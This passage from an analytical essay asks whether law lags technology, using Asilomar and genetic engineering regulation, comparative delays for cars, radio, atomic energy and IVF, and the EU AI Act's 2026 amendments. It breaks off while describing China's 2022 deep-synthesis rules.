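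The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Dworkin (1978), in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting*, gives an eyewitness account as one of four lawyers there, among more than 130 scientists and 16 journalists. The scientists spent three days on technical papers, and the chair put off questions about public policy until Wednesday night. The organisers then wrote a statement of some 2,500 words overnight, handed it out at 8:30 on Thursday morning, and had to finish by noon. People read out amendments too fast for others to write down. Anyone who asked for more time was told that the wording need not be perfect because this was not a legal document. The Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg complained that the organisers were railroading the meeting, but the statement passed by a large majority.

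The Asilomar statement ended the moratorium and replaced it with containment, with precautions matched to the estimated danger of each experiment. There were four levels of physical containment, ranging from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed rooms, and three of biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. An advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, met straight after Asilomar and spent a year turning the statement into detailed guidelines, which the NIH issued in June 1976.

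That month, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on Harvard's plan to build a laboratory for some of the riskier experiments. Mayor Alfred Vellucci was a long-standing critic of the university. In July the council asked for a halt to such work in the city and then appointed a review board of residents, none of them specialists in the field. The board heard both sides for several months and concluded that the research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards. In February 1977 the council made these conditions local law.

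In June 1980 the Supreme Court ruled, in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty*, that an inventor could patent a living organism. In June 1986 the Reagan administration published a framework that divided the regulation of biotechnology among existing agencies, mainly those for food and drugs, agriculture and the environment. The officials who wrote it decided that existing laws were enough, and that agencies should regulate the products rather than the process of making them.

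The table gives the timing of each step relative to Boyer's talk in June 1973 and to October 1982, when American regulators approved the first drug made with the new method, human insulin produced in bacteria.

| Response | Date | After the method | Relative to the first drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for a moratorium | July 1974 | 1 year | 8 years before |
| Asilomar statement | February 1975 | 1 year 8 months | 7 years 8 months before |
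| NIH guidelines | June 1976 | 3 years | 6 years before |
| Cambridge law | February 1977 | 3 years 8 months | 5 years 8 months before |
| Patent ruling | June 1980 | 7 years | 2 years before |
| Federal framework | June 1986 | 13 years | 3 years 8 months after |

Every response came after the method, so on one reading the claim that law follows holds. But the usual complaint about lag is that people use a technology for years without suitable rules, and here most of the rules came before there was anything to sell. Even the 1986 framework was not late in that sense, because drug regulators already had the power to examine insulin and the first genetically modified food did not reach American shops until 1994. If lag is measured from the first serious harm, which is how Ogburn dated the need for accident laws, there is no lag to measure, because the engineered bacteria that people feared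 in 1975 have not made the public ill.

### Who had to obey, and what it cost

The Asilomar statement had no legal force anywhere. In the United States it was advice to a federal agency. The 1976 guidelines went further, since a scientist who broke them could lose NIH money, but researchers without federal funds followed them voluntarily. In the foreword to a memoir by Donald Fredrickson, who ran the NIH at the time, the ethicist LeRoy Walters explains that this worked fairly well because nearly all the research was in universities and the government paid for most of it.

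Walters, who served on the advisory committee, also describes how the NIH handled a violation. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA without permission to try to treat two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. The NIH investigated, and Cline lost standing for federal grants over the next three years. That is a serious penalty for an academic, but it would not have affected a company that paid for its own research. Genentech and Eli Lilly sent their plans to the committee voluntarily, whereas the Cambridge law applied to everyone in the city.

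The organisers of Asilomar also decided what counted as a risk. They dealt with accidents that might infect laboratory workers or the public, and explicitly excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of human beings. *CRISPR Democracy*, an essay that Jasanoff, Krishanu Saha and Benjamin Hurlbut published in *Issues in Science and Technology* in 2015, lists other omissions. Hardly anyone discussed the effects on other species, and nobody discussed how factory production would differ from laboratory work, who would own the results, or what would happen to farmers. The scientists did not consider the deliberate release of engineered organisms because they felt unable to assess it, and the 1976 guidelines postponed the question by prohibiting such releases. The NIH later allowed exceptions, and in 1984 a federal judge blocked a planned field test of modified bacteria because the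 agency had not properly studied its effect on the environment.

The moratorium itself delayed little research. It stopped three types of experiment and lasted seven months, from the July call to the February meeting, although Dworkin speaks of two years. The guidelines caused more delay. Walters estimates that Asilomar and the committee together delayed the whole field by two or three years at most. Fredrickson thought the restrictions also made the dangers of the work harder to assess, because scientists could not do the necessary experiments. Much of the delay came from a drafting mistake. The 1976 guidelines contained no clear procedure for changing them, so every proposal to relax a rule looked like an attempt to break it. By 1979 Maxine Singer, who had helped raise the alarm in 1973, was complaining that the committee was relaxing the rules too slowly. Most restrictions had gone by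 about 1982.

The Asilomar meeting did some good even though the feared bacteria never appeared. People were moving into the field from other sciences with little training in handling microbes, and Berg later counted better laboratory safety among the meeting's most important results.

### How patent law helped to make an industry

In 1972 Ananda Chakrabarty, a microbiologist at General Electric, applied for a patent on a bacterium he had bred to break down crude oil. The patent office refused it because, in its view, the law did not cover living things, and the case took eight years to reach the Supreme Court. Five of the nine justices decided that the test was whether a person had made the thing, not whether it was alive.

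Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that refusing patents would not stop scientists from exploring the unknown "any more than Canute could command the tides". Jasanoff criticizes this sentence for presenting the Court as powerless when Burger and four colleagues were in fact creating a new kind of property. The dissenting justices thought Congress should decide, which suggests the result was not inevitable.

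The timing fits her view that the ruling helped create the industry. In October 1980, four months after the ruling, Genentech sold shares to the public. The price rose from $35 to more than $80 within the first hour, though the company had no drug on the market. In December, Stanford obtained the first patent on the Cohen–Boyer method, and Congress passed the Bayh–Dole Act, which allowed universities and small firms to own inventions from federally funded research. McElheny (2015), in *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"*, recalls that politicians had come to see biotechnology as an important industry that Japan might take if America faltered. Fredrickson, looking back, feared that the ruling and the Act had pushed biomedical research too far towards private ownership.

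The genetic engineering industry predates the Supreme Court's 1980 ruling in Diamond v. Chakrabarty. Boyer and a partner founded Genentech in 1976, and its scientists had bacteria producing human insulin in 1978. Chakrabarty had not used recombinant DNA, but had moved natural genetic material between bacteria by older methods. So much else changed in 1980 that nobody can say how many companies or how much investment resulted from the ruling alone. The safer claim is that judges and legislators decided who could own the results of genetic engineering, and that investors cared about those decisions.

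Later rulings support the same conclusion. In 1990 the Supreme Court of California decided that John Moore, a leukaemia patient whose doctors had developed a valuable cell line from his spleen, had no property in his own cells. Jasanoff sees a pattern in which American courts side with the party that looks like the innovator, which is often also the richer one. Two or three selected cases do not establish a pattern, but *Moore* does show that a court could choose who would profit from a new technology, and that the choice was not a technical one.

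### Did the scientists plan ahead?

Ogburn allowed for cases like this, though he thought they required extensive planning, prediction and control. On the more favourable view of Asilomar, the biologists managed that. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* calls their response "remarkably swift", and Walters regards the committee's early years as a model for introducing a risky technology.

The scientists who met in 1975 planned, and they had control because the field was small, its leaders knew one another, and one agency provided most of the money. Their prediction was poor, since nobody could then say how likely a dangerous bacterium was. James Watson, who had signed the call for a moratorium, soon decided that it had been a mistake. Biologists already knew from experience that mutant organisms tend to be feeble, and they later learned that DNA often moves between different organisms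 in nature. The meeting had not planned for the controversies that did follow, over modified crops, patents and the price of drugs.

This suggests that Ogburn set the requirements for early action too high. The scientists did not need to foresee what would happen, only to agree that they didn't know, to have some control over the people doing the work, and to be able to loosen the rules when the evidence came in. Control is the hard part, and it is much easier to get before an industry exists.

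By 1985 the same committee had published guidance for anyone who wanted to put recombinant DNA into patients. This was five years before the first authorised experiment, in 1990, but five years after Cline tried gene therapy without permission in 1980.

### Or did they keep others out?

Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of science, takes a much less favourable view. In *Taking responsibility* (2025), he argues that Asilomar's real legacy is a habit of self-regulation, in which scientists define the problem, write the rules and expect the public to be grateful. He thinks this protects their freedom for a while but produces distrust in the long run. Jasanoff's Oxford lecture links this habit to the law-lag narrative, because if law is always too slow, leaving the rules to scientists looks like the only sensible course.

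Good evidence supports the part about control. Dworkin reports that speakers at Asilomar repeatedly said that avoiding outside control was crucial. Senator Edward Kennedy complained afterwards that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." A group of scientists who opposed the research stayed away and sent an open letter, in which they accused molecular biologists of taking a decision that belonged to the public. *CRISPR Democracy* describes self-regulation as a way for biologists to head off legislation, and notes that it worked. Several bills came before Congress in 1977 and 1978, but none passed.

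The part about law lag is harder to show. Dworkin did believe in it. He opens his article by claiming that ordinary legal institutions cannot cope with rapid scientific advance, then asks whether meetings like Asilomar might do better and concludes that they would not. But he was a lawyer, and the scientists he describes were afraid that legislators would act too soon and too harshly, so they did not think the law was slow. The idea that law could never have kept up may have mattered more later, when scientists cited Asilomar as a precedent, than it did in 1975.

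Dworkin used his twenty minutes to explain that if anyone were injured as a result of the work, the scientists might have to pay damages under ordinary negligence law. Lawyers would have found this elementary, but it shocked the scientists. The next morning, several of the people who drafted the statement told him that the legal talks had strongly influenced it. Much the same liability rules that Ogburn had thought hopelessly out of date for factories made a group of biologists more careful overnight in 1975, before any new statute.

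People outside science did gain some influence. Cambridge wrote its own law. In late 1978 the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare pressed the NIH to put more of them on the advisory committee, and when some of Asilomar's organisers later wanted to abolish the committee, Fredrickson kept it. Hurlbut's claim about distrust is also hard to test. The fiercest opposition to modified crops came from outside the United States, in countries where Asilomar had less influence on how people were governed. He could answer that American companies were selling those crops abroad on the basis of American assurances, but then trade is at least as likely a cause of the opposition.

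The two views of Asilomar conflict less than they seem to. The biologists acted early on the danger they understood, and they also kept decisions about it among themselves. People disagree more over what an adequate response would have been. Those who think the problem was infection say the lag ended in 1976. For those who think it was ownership, farming and the power to decide, there was still no adequate institution in 1986, and perhaps there is none now.

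### Can co-production say when a rule will come?

Co-production describes the whole story well. The biologists' idea of risk shaped the guidelines, the guidelines shaped which experiments they did, and the patent rules shaped which results they turned into products. A history of only the technology or only the law would miss much of this influence.

Co-production would have described the opposite history equally well. If Congress had passed a strict law in 1977 and the industry had grown up in Switzerland, Jasanoff's approach would show how American fears and American biology had formed together. If the scientists had ignored the dangers until 1990, it could show how neglect and rapid growth had supported each other. The approach gives no reason to expect the guidelines in 1976 rather than ten years later. Ogburn's 1957 definition of lag has the same weakness because it allows any part of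 a culture to change first.

Jasanoff acknowledges this. She writes that co-production should not claim "lawlike consistency and predictive power", that it calls for illustration rather than proof, and that prediction is "the hardest case" for it. She calls it an idiom, a way of describing things that keeps writers from making major omissions.

Her best defence is that co-production may help to predict the form of a response even if it can't predict the date. She argues that institutions store ways of solving problems and that people fall back on them when faced with something unfamiliar, so an observer who knows a country's habits can predict a good deal of what it will do. The record after 1975 offers some support. The Reagan administration regulated biotechnology through existing agencies and statutes, and for gene therapy the NIH adapted the committee it had set up for bacteria. In March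 2015, after the discovery of CRISPR, a cheap and precise way to edit genes, a group that included Berg and David Baltimore, another of the organisers of Asilomar, called for a moratorium on making changes that people would pass on to their children. The National Academy of Sciences then announced a meeting of experts, a response that could have been predicted from the events of 1975.

That prediction could have failed. Congress might have taken up gene editing first, or the Academy might have begun with public hearings. But this was a fairly easy test, because Berg and Baltimore had been at Asilomar and were deliberately repeating it. A better test would be a country or a profession with no such memory. German constitutional law protects the embryo from fertilisation, so on Jasanoff's approach one would expect tighter limits on reproductive medicine there than in the United States. The German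 parliament did allow genetic testing of embryos only under strict conditions after its ethics council reported in 2011, but it acted two decades after doctors elsewhere had begun to use the test. Someone who knew German habits could have predicted roughly what the law would look like, but not when it would come.

A simpler explanation for the dates of the American calls for restraint is that each followed a technical advance, and the scientists who understood the advance were the first to react. Biologists asked for a moratorium a year after Boyer described his method, and again about three years after the discovery that made CRISPR a practical tool. Ogburn's claim about the order of events holds for those two steps, but it does not predict which risks the scientists would choose to discuss.

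## Whether past delays can date future ones

The American legal response to the car came a year early or 64 years late, depending on which law and start date one picks. Figures that vary this much can't help anyone forecast when a law on a new technology will come unless someone measures every case by the same rule. Ogburn thought only measurement could establish the length of each lag. But if the lags proved similar in length, a typical delay would be a useful guide.

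### Five technologies by the same rule

The table below measures delays from two start dates, the technology's first working example in the country concerned and the year its use became widespread. The two end dates are the first binding rule written in response to the technology and the creation of a specialised public body. The table covers cars, radio broadcasting and genetic engineering in the United States, as well as atomic energy and in vitro fertilisation.

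The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. The Act created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which owned nearly all the country's nuclear material and decided who could work with it. Congress could move quickly because the technology already belonged to the government and there was no private industry to object. Members argued mostly about whether the military or civilians should control the technology.

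In July 1978 Lesley Brown, an Englishwoman, gave birth to the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation, in which an egg is fertilised outside the body. Four years later the British government appointed a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock. In 1984 the committee recommended a licensing authority and a ban on research on embryos more than 14 days after fertilisation. Parliament adopted both in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, so half of the 12-year delay came after the committee had published a workable plan. Doctors and research funders ran a voluntary licensing scheme in the meantime.

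| Technology | First example | Wide use | First binding rule | Specialised body | Years to rule, from first example / wide use | Years to body, from first example / wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, US | 1893 | 1910 | 1901 | 1966 | 8 / −9 | 73 / 56 |
| Radio broadcasting, US | 1920 | 1922 | 1927 | 1927 | 7 / 5 | 7 / 5 |
| Atomic energy, US | 1945 | 1957 | 1946 | 1946 | 1 / −11 | 1 / −11 |
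| Genetic engineering, US | 1973 | 1982 | 1977 | 1975 | 4 / −5 | 2 / −7 |
| IVF, Britain | 1978 | No clear date | 1990 | 1990 | 12 / – | 12 / – |

The delays are differences between calendar years, so each may be off by a year. The table dates wide use from the year when Americans had registered nearly half a million cars, the year when the number of radio stations passed 500, the opening of the first full-scale American nuclear power station, and the approval of the first genetically engineered drug. IVF has no comparable date, because only some couples need it.

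The first binding rule came 1 to 12 years after a technology's first working example, with a median of 7 years. Specialised bodies came 1 to 73 years after it. Relative to wide use, rules came anywhere from 11 years before to 5 years after, and specialised bodies from 11 years before to 56 years after.

A forecast for advanced AI could take the 2020 release of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as the first working example, and the November 2022 release of its chatbot ChatGPT as the start of wide use. Counting from GPT-3, the table gives a binding rule between 2021 and 2032 and a specialised body between 2021 and 2093. Counting from ChatGPT, it gives a rule between 2011 and 2027, a range that begins more than a decade before ChatGPT existed.

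Even the narrowest of these ranges deserves limited confidence. The five cases are not a random sample. They are famous partly because people fought over laws for them, so the table provides no evidence about technologies that never needed one. Even if these cases and the next one were random draws from the same pool, the next delay would be equally likely to take any of the six places in order of length. It would have a two-in-three chance of falling between the shortest and the longest of the five, and a one-in-six chance of being longer than all of them.

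Some entries depend on what counts as a specialised body. The one for genetic engineering is the advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health, which could not punish anyone itself. If the body must have its own legal powers, the United States has never created one for genetic engineering, and the delay is 53 years so far. The 73-year delay for cars would be far shorter if state registration offices counted.

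### The pacing problem

Forecasting from past cases means assuming that delays stay about the same length, but many legal scholars think they are growing. The pacing problem is the claim that technology now changes faster than law can, so the gap between them widens. In 2011, the legal scholar Gary Marchant argued that the problem has two parts. Legislators write laws as though current technology will not change, and legislatures, agencies and courts are getting slower.

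Cultural lag is the interval between two changes, and it could be ten years for every technology without ever growing. The pacing problem compares the speeds of technological and legal change. It is narrower than cultural lag, which Ogburn applied to customs and beliefs as well as laws. Ogburn came close to describing the pacing problem when he wrote that inventions accumulate like compound interest and that lags would pile up if the pace kept increasing, but he did not claim that legislatures were slowing down.

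Marchant gave figures for the speed of technology. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years for 250 years, and patent applications worldwide grew by 4.7 percent a year between 1995 and 2005. He relied on examples and statements by experts in many fields for the speed of the law. One example was the Delaney Clause of 1958, in which Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals. Scientists soon learned that about half of all chemicals do so at very high doses, but Congress did not change the rule until 1996.

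That is a long delay, but it doesn't show that delays are getting longer. Showing that would require measuring delays of the same type in different periods, which the examples don't do. In the table's five cases, ordered by first working example, the delays to the first rule were 8, 7, 1, 4 and 12 years. Five cases are too few to rule out a trend, but they show no sign of one. The US Office of Technology Assessment had already made the same complaint in 1986.

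The best evidence that the law has slowed concerns American federal agencies. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) describes how agencies must now produce cost-benefit analyses and environmental assessments and prepare for lawsuits before they issue even a routine rule. Administrative lawyers call this ossification. Scholars still disagree about how much it slows rulemaking. Ossification would explain a slow regulation better than a slow statute, and it does not obviously apply to countries with other procedures.

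Growth in inventions is also a poor measure of how much new law people need, because existing law often covers new technology. Murder is a crime whether the killer uses bare hands or a new device. The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, points out that nobody had to change the law for the electric can opener. She found that lawyers had used the metaphor of a race between law and technology for railways, IVF, computers and the internet, usually without explaining it. In an earlier article, *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, she objected that writers seldom say what "keeping up" would mean.

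Bennett Moses replaces the idea of a race between law and technology with four problems. People may want a special law to restrict or encourage the new technology. They may be unsure how an existing rule applies, as the Maine tax assessors were when a farmer used his car as a machine. An old rule may cover too much or too little. The reason for a rule may also have disappeared. Separating these problems is more useful than treating them as a single gap because each can start and end at a different time. A court might settle an uncertainty in two years while the legislature takes twenty to write a special law. The table covers only special laws, so it probably makes the legal system as a whole look slower than it was. Joshua Fairfield, in *Runaway Technology*, goes further, arguing that law can keep up with technology and is often far ahead of it.

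### The Collingridge dilemma and the risk of acting early

The British scholar David Collingridge described a different difficulty in 1980. While a technology is young, people can control it, but they do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

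Collingridge's dilemma would apply even to a legislature that could pass a law in a day. Ogburn blamed delay on features of institutions and societies, whereas Collingridge argued that there is good reason to wait while a technology's effects are unknown, but that waiting makes the technology harder to control. His dilemma also doesn't address whether the problem is getting worse. The history of American streets fits the dilemma fairly well. In 1905 city governments could still have kept cars slow, but few people could have foreseen the 210,000 traffic deaths of the 1920s. By 1930 the deaths were obvious, but people had begun to arrange their cities around fast cars.

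Collingridge's dilemma fits genetic engineering less well, because the biologists imposed limits in 1975 without knowing the risks and relaxed them as evidence came in. Their approach was close to the remedy Collingridge proposed. Genus and Stirling complain that writers cite the dilemma far more often than the rest of his work, which recommends choices that people can easily correct. He advised keeping several technical options open and preferred many small units to a few huge ones. The 1976 guidelines would have met that standard better if they had included a procedure for revision.

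Dickinson thinks early law does more harm than waiting. In his account, people first marvel at a new technology, then fear it and then legislate too much. The Catholic Church, for example, welcomed printing but later required papal approval for new books and listed the ones Catholics could not read. American comic-book publishers adopted a strict code in 1954 after Senate hearings blamed comics for juvenile crime. His case study is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which made it a crime to exceed "authorized access" to a computer. Prosecutors and litigants stretched the phrase for decades. In 2021 the Supreme Court rejected the government's reading, under which using a false name on Facebook could have been a crime. It ruled 6–3 that the phrase did not cover a police officer who looked up a licence plate for private reasons in a database he had permission to use.

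Dickinson would leave most problems to general law, such as negligence, contract and fraud, which judges adapt case by case. His examples show that people write bad rules early, and Britain's Red Flag Act and the first genetic engineering guidelines, both later relaxed, are further examples. But he picked his cases because they went wrong, and he doesn't count the early laws that worked. With printing, rulers censored books to protect their own power, which is a different fault from misjudging a technology.

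The history of industrial accidents is the main evidence against him. For half a century, injured American workers had exactly the general law he recommends. Judges had adapted it to industry in the employers' favour, and many workers received nothing. If he is right about AI, legislators or courts will narrow or repeal many of the first AI-specific rules. If general law leaves most people who suffer serious losses uncompensated, as it did in 1905, his advice to wait will have been wrong.

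### Ogburn's own forecasts

Ogburn tried to make his theory useful to governments, and two federal reports show how. *Recent Social Trends* (1933), the report of President Hoover's committee, listed social effects of radio. A notice in *Education by Radio* (1933) put the number at 150 and presented the effects as contributions to the nation's progress. Regular broadcasting was then twelve years old, so the committee was describing effects that people could already observe, not forecasting them. Making such a list before 1920 would have been a much harder test.

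According to *Innovation Without the Word*, the 1937 report *Technological Trends and National Policy* was the first major public attempt to identify inventions that might change American life over the next 10 to 25 years. Inouye and Süsskind (1977) called it the first modern technology assessment. Its method depended on the lag between an invention and its full use. If that lag lasts decades, the inventions that would matter in the 1950s already existed in 1937, and a careful committee could find them.

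That reasoning works for inventions that develop slowly. Television, plastics and the mechanical cotton picker were on the committee's list of inventions to watch and became important, although gasoline from coal, also on the list, did not. The committee could not have listed the atomic bomb, because chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission only in December 1938. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act less than eight years later, well within the 33 years that Ogburn and Gilfillan thought a typical invention needed to reach the market.

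The closest thing to a check on Ogburn's accuracy is a study of American forecasters in general. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions from that half-century with what happened and found that less than half had come true or were coming true. Experts did no better than other people. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Ogburn may have been better or worse than average, but the lower accuracy for effects matters for his theory because, if lag theory is right, the date of a law is an effect of technology.

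Forecasting is easier where a trend is steady. Albright (2002) reviewed forecasts made in 1967 and found that about 80 percent of those on computers and communications were correct, compared with less than half in every other field. Computers were already improving and getting cheaper at a visible rate. Ogburn was proud of his finding that "trend lines seldom change their direction very sharply" (quoted in American Sociological Association, *William F. Ogburn*, 2009). But legislation does not follow such a trend line, as the long wait for a broadcasting law showed.

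### Kim's two curves

In *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI*, Taeyoon Kim (2026), an independent researcher, turns Ogburn's theory into a mathematical model and applies it to the European Union's AI Act. The model has two S-shaped curves that rise from 0 to 1, one for the spread of the technology and one for the share of the technology that institutions cover. The "total social burden" is the area between the curves while technology is ahead.

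The institutional curve depends on two numbers. *L* is the time before the law starts to take effect, when coverage is 10 percent. *D* is the time it then takes to go from 10 to 90 percent. Since the curve is symmetrical, it reaches one half at

*L* + *D*/2 = 1.67 + 1.0 = 2.67 years.

Kim's figure of 1.67 years is the 610 days between the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and the Act's entry into force on 1 August 2024. The two years of rollout come from the Act's timetable. Kim assumes that the technology curve reaches one half after one year and bases its growth rate on the six-month doubling time of the computing power used to train AI models.

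Kim then tries two improvements. Starting a year earlier reduces the burden by 64.2 percent, while cutting the rollout from two years to one reduces it by 30.3 percent. The paper concludes that governments gain more by starting early than by enforcing efficiently.

These numbers can be approximated without a simulation. Cutting *L* by a year makes the institutional midpoint a year earlier, while cutting *D* by a year makes it half a year earlier because the formula divides *D* by two. The area between two complete S-curves of this kind equals the distance between their midpoints, which here is 2.67 − 1 = 1.67 years. Cutting *L* by a year therefore removes 60 percent of the area, and cutting *D* by a year removes 30 percent. Kim's figures differ slightly because the model excludes everything before ChatGPT's release and any period when institutions are ahead.

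The two-to-one advantage in moving the midpoint would therefore hold whatever the EU had done. Even if the law had taken twenty years to start, cutting a year from that delay would move the midpoint twice as far as cutting a year from the rollout. The advantage also depends on cutting the same number of years from each. Halving *L* moves the midpoint further than halving *D* only if the rollout takes less than twice as long as the delay before it. With a five-year rollout and the same *L*, halving the rollout would move the midpoint further. The model doesn't show which of the two is easier to shorten, which a government would want to know.

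Kim accepts some of this and calls the figures illustrations of a structure, not precise predictions, because the model rests on theoretical assumptions and lacks extensive historical data. Kim also suggests fitting the model to the spread of the internet and mobile phones. That would improve the technology curve, which now implies that generative AI was already 20 percent of the way to full diffusion on the day ChatGPT appeared. The growth of computing power does not measure how many people use AI or are harmed by it.

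The start date is a more serious difficulty. Kim first describes *L* as the delay before legislative discussions begin, but measures it from ChatGPT's release to the date the Act entered into force. The European Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, 19 months before that release, so *L* as first described would be about −1.6 years. The Act took about 39 months to go from proposal to entry into force, and Kim's measurement leaves out the first half. The model thus treats legislators as having started late, although they started before the release of the technology that supposedly prompted them.

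### What each account predicts for AI

If the dates of past laws give such a wide range, it is more useful to test whether each explanation of delay predicts something the others do not. The following predictions come from cases before AI, and each needs an observation that would count against it.

Ogburn's 1922 theory predicts that people will use advanced AI widely before any legislature makes binding rules for it. It predicts that companies and professional groups, which are closest to the technology, will set policies and standards first, governments will then pass laws, and public bodies with their own experts and powers will mostly come late. The table suggests that the first binding rule will come within about 12 years of the first working example. A law made for advanced AI and in force before its wide use would be evidence against the predicted order, and several such laws would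 be strong evidence. If existing law on negligence, fraud or discrimination dealt well with most of the harm, the claim that old institutions fit worse would be wrong. Delays that differed by decades between countries using the same models would be evidence against general causes, as with the accident laws.

If Kingdon and Birkland are right about triggering events, there should be long quiet periods, then several measures within months of a disaster, a scandal or a sudden public success. The measures should resemble drafts that already existed. New bodies should also appear in these bursts, perhaps set up hurriedly and with modest powers. The radio laws came between four and seventeen months after the events that prompted them. If the main AI laws came more than about eighteen months after any such event, that would count against this account. Laws that came sooner would be only weak support,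 because AI is in the news so often that almost any law will follow some event within eighteen months. A fair test would be to choose the important events without looking at the laws, then check whether legislators acted more often in the months after them than at other times. It would also count against the account if large events brought no response even though drafts were ready.

Interest-group accounts hold that the timing of laws depends on who gains from them. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that a few firms with a great deal at stake will usually have more influence on rules than millions of consumers with a little at stake each. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler et al., 2026) applies his argument to AI. The argument predicts that laws will pass soon after the largest AI companies come to prefer them, as employers came to prefer workers' compensation,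 and will stall while those companies expect to lose. It also predicts that the laws will cost small rivals more than large firms, and that oversight bodies will depend on the companies for information and staff and lack the power to stop a product. A legislature that imposed expensive duties mainly on the largest companies over their united opposition, or an oversight body that blocked a leading company's model against the company's wishes, would be strong evidence against this account. The account would also have difficulty explaining a law that failed for years even though the companies agreed on it and nobody organised against it.

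Co-production doesn't predict when institutions will respond, so no delay can count against it, but it does suggest that they will reuse familiar solutions. American officials divided the regulation of genetic engineering among existing agencies, so they would probably do the same with AI and call on expert committees. Britain set up an inquiry for IVF and then a specialised authority, so a new expert body for AI would fit that pattern. The European Community passed a directive in 1990 that regulated genetic engineering by name, which makes a law written specifically for AI likely in Europe. The prediction would be wrong if the United States created a single licensing agency for AI while the European Union relied on its existing laws, or if all three adopted the same arrangements without copying one another.

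Jasanoff's approach also implies that legislators will borrow the companies' own categories and tests, and that companies will change how they build models because of the rules. If developers only added paperwork and built the same systems they would have built anyway, law would have followed technology as Ogburn described, even if the law had come first.

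## AI laws compared with the predictions

The European Union's AI Act is the hardest case for the idea that law trails technology, because the European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, when few people outside the industry had used a large language model. If laws fit badly because they come late, the Act should have fitted well, but legislators added a set of rules before passing it and rewrote parts of it in July 2026, six days before some of its heaviest duties would have begun.

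### Europe's early law

The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and put heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as choosing between job applicants or running a power grid. Most other systems faced few duties or none. This suited the products of 2021, when a program usually did one job. A general-purpose model can do almost any of these jobs, so the proposal had no clear place for it until somebody put it to a particular use. Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm, in their 2023 New Atlantis essay *How the State Built This AI Moment*, attribute the gap partly to lobbying by large technology companies to put the duties on the businesses that deployed their models.

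Some legislators had seen the gap before ChatGPT. EU member states' governments began drafting provisions on general-purpose AI in late 2021. On 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT appeared, they adopted a common position that left most of the details for later. The European Parliament voted in June 2023 for specific duties on "foundation models", and negotiators settled the main points that December. Under the final text, companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe must document them and publish a summary of the training data. Companies whose models took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train must normally also test for serious dangers, reduce them and report incidents. ChatGPT turned general-purpose AI from a side issue into one of the main issues in a law that was already being negotiated.

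The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), entered into force on 1 August 2024, with four application dates from February 2025 to August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing some of them. Parliament and the member states reached a deal on 7 May 2026, which the Commission welcomed in a press release, *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). Parliament approved the text on 16 June in a resolution titled *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). According to ComplexDiscovery, a legal news site, the member states gave final approval on 29 June and kept the general application date of 2 August 2026. The amendments took effect on 27 July.

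| Rules | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| First bans on certain uses | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| General date for the rest of the Act | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-made content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
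| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators moved the high-risk dates because the technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise companies. The Commission had originally asked for the standards by April 2025. Legislators also loosened some rules. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI, but now they need only take steps to support that understanding. A narrower definition of "safety component" takes some systems out of the high-risk category, and AI in machinery moves to the separate law on machines.

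EU legislators tightened one part of the AI Act by banning AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. They cited the spread of such tools since the Act was adopted. The Commission's proposal had not included these bans, but legislators added them after users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people around the start of 2026.

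The Act fitted badly for different reasons. Its drafters did not foresee how important general-purpose models would become, which is a failure of prediction. People found a harmful use for image generators after the law had passed, which is the sort of misfit Ogburn described. The postponed duties could have applied in August 2026 as far as the technology was concerned, but one institution was ready before the others it depended on. That lag was between parts of what Ogburn called adaptive culture, much as changes in negligence law had come before workers' compensation.

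The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" close to Collingridge's. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and governments that wait for proof may leave people exposed. The EU acted early but did not entrench much, since amending the parts of its AI Act that were not ready took 250 days from proposal, compared with 39 months for the original Act. Companies that had prepared for the August 2026 deadline still bore some of the cost of the mistake.

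### Other governments, the same models

On 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release, the Cyberspace Administration of China and two ministries issued rules on "deep synthesis", meaning text, images, sound and video that software generates or alters. The definition included question-and-answer dialogue, so the rules covered chatbots when they took effect on 10 January 2023. Providers must check users' identities and label content that could mislead people.

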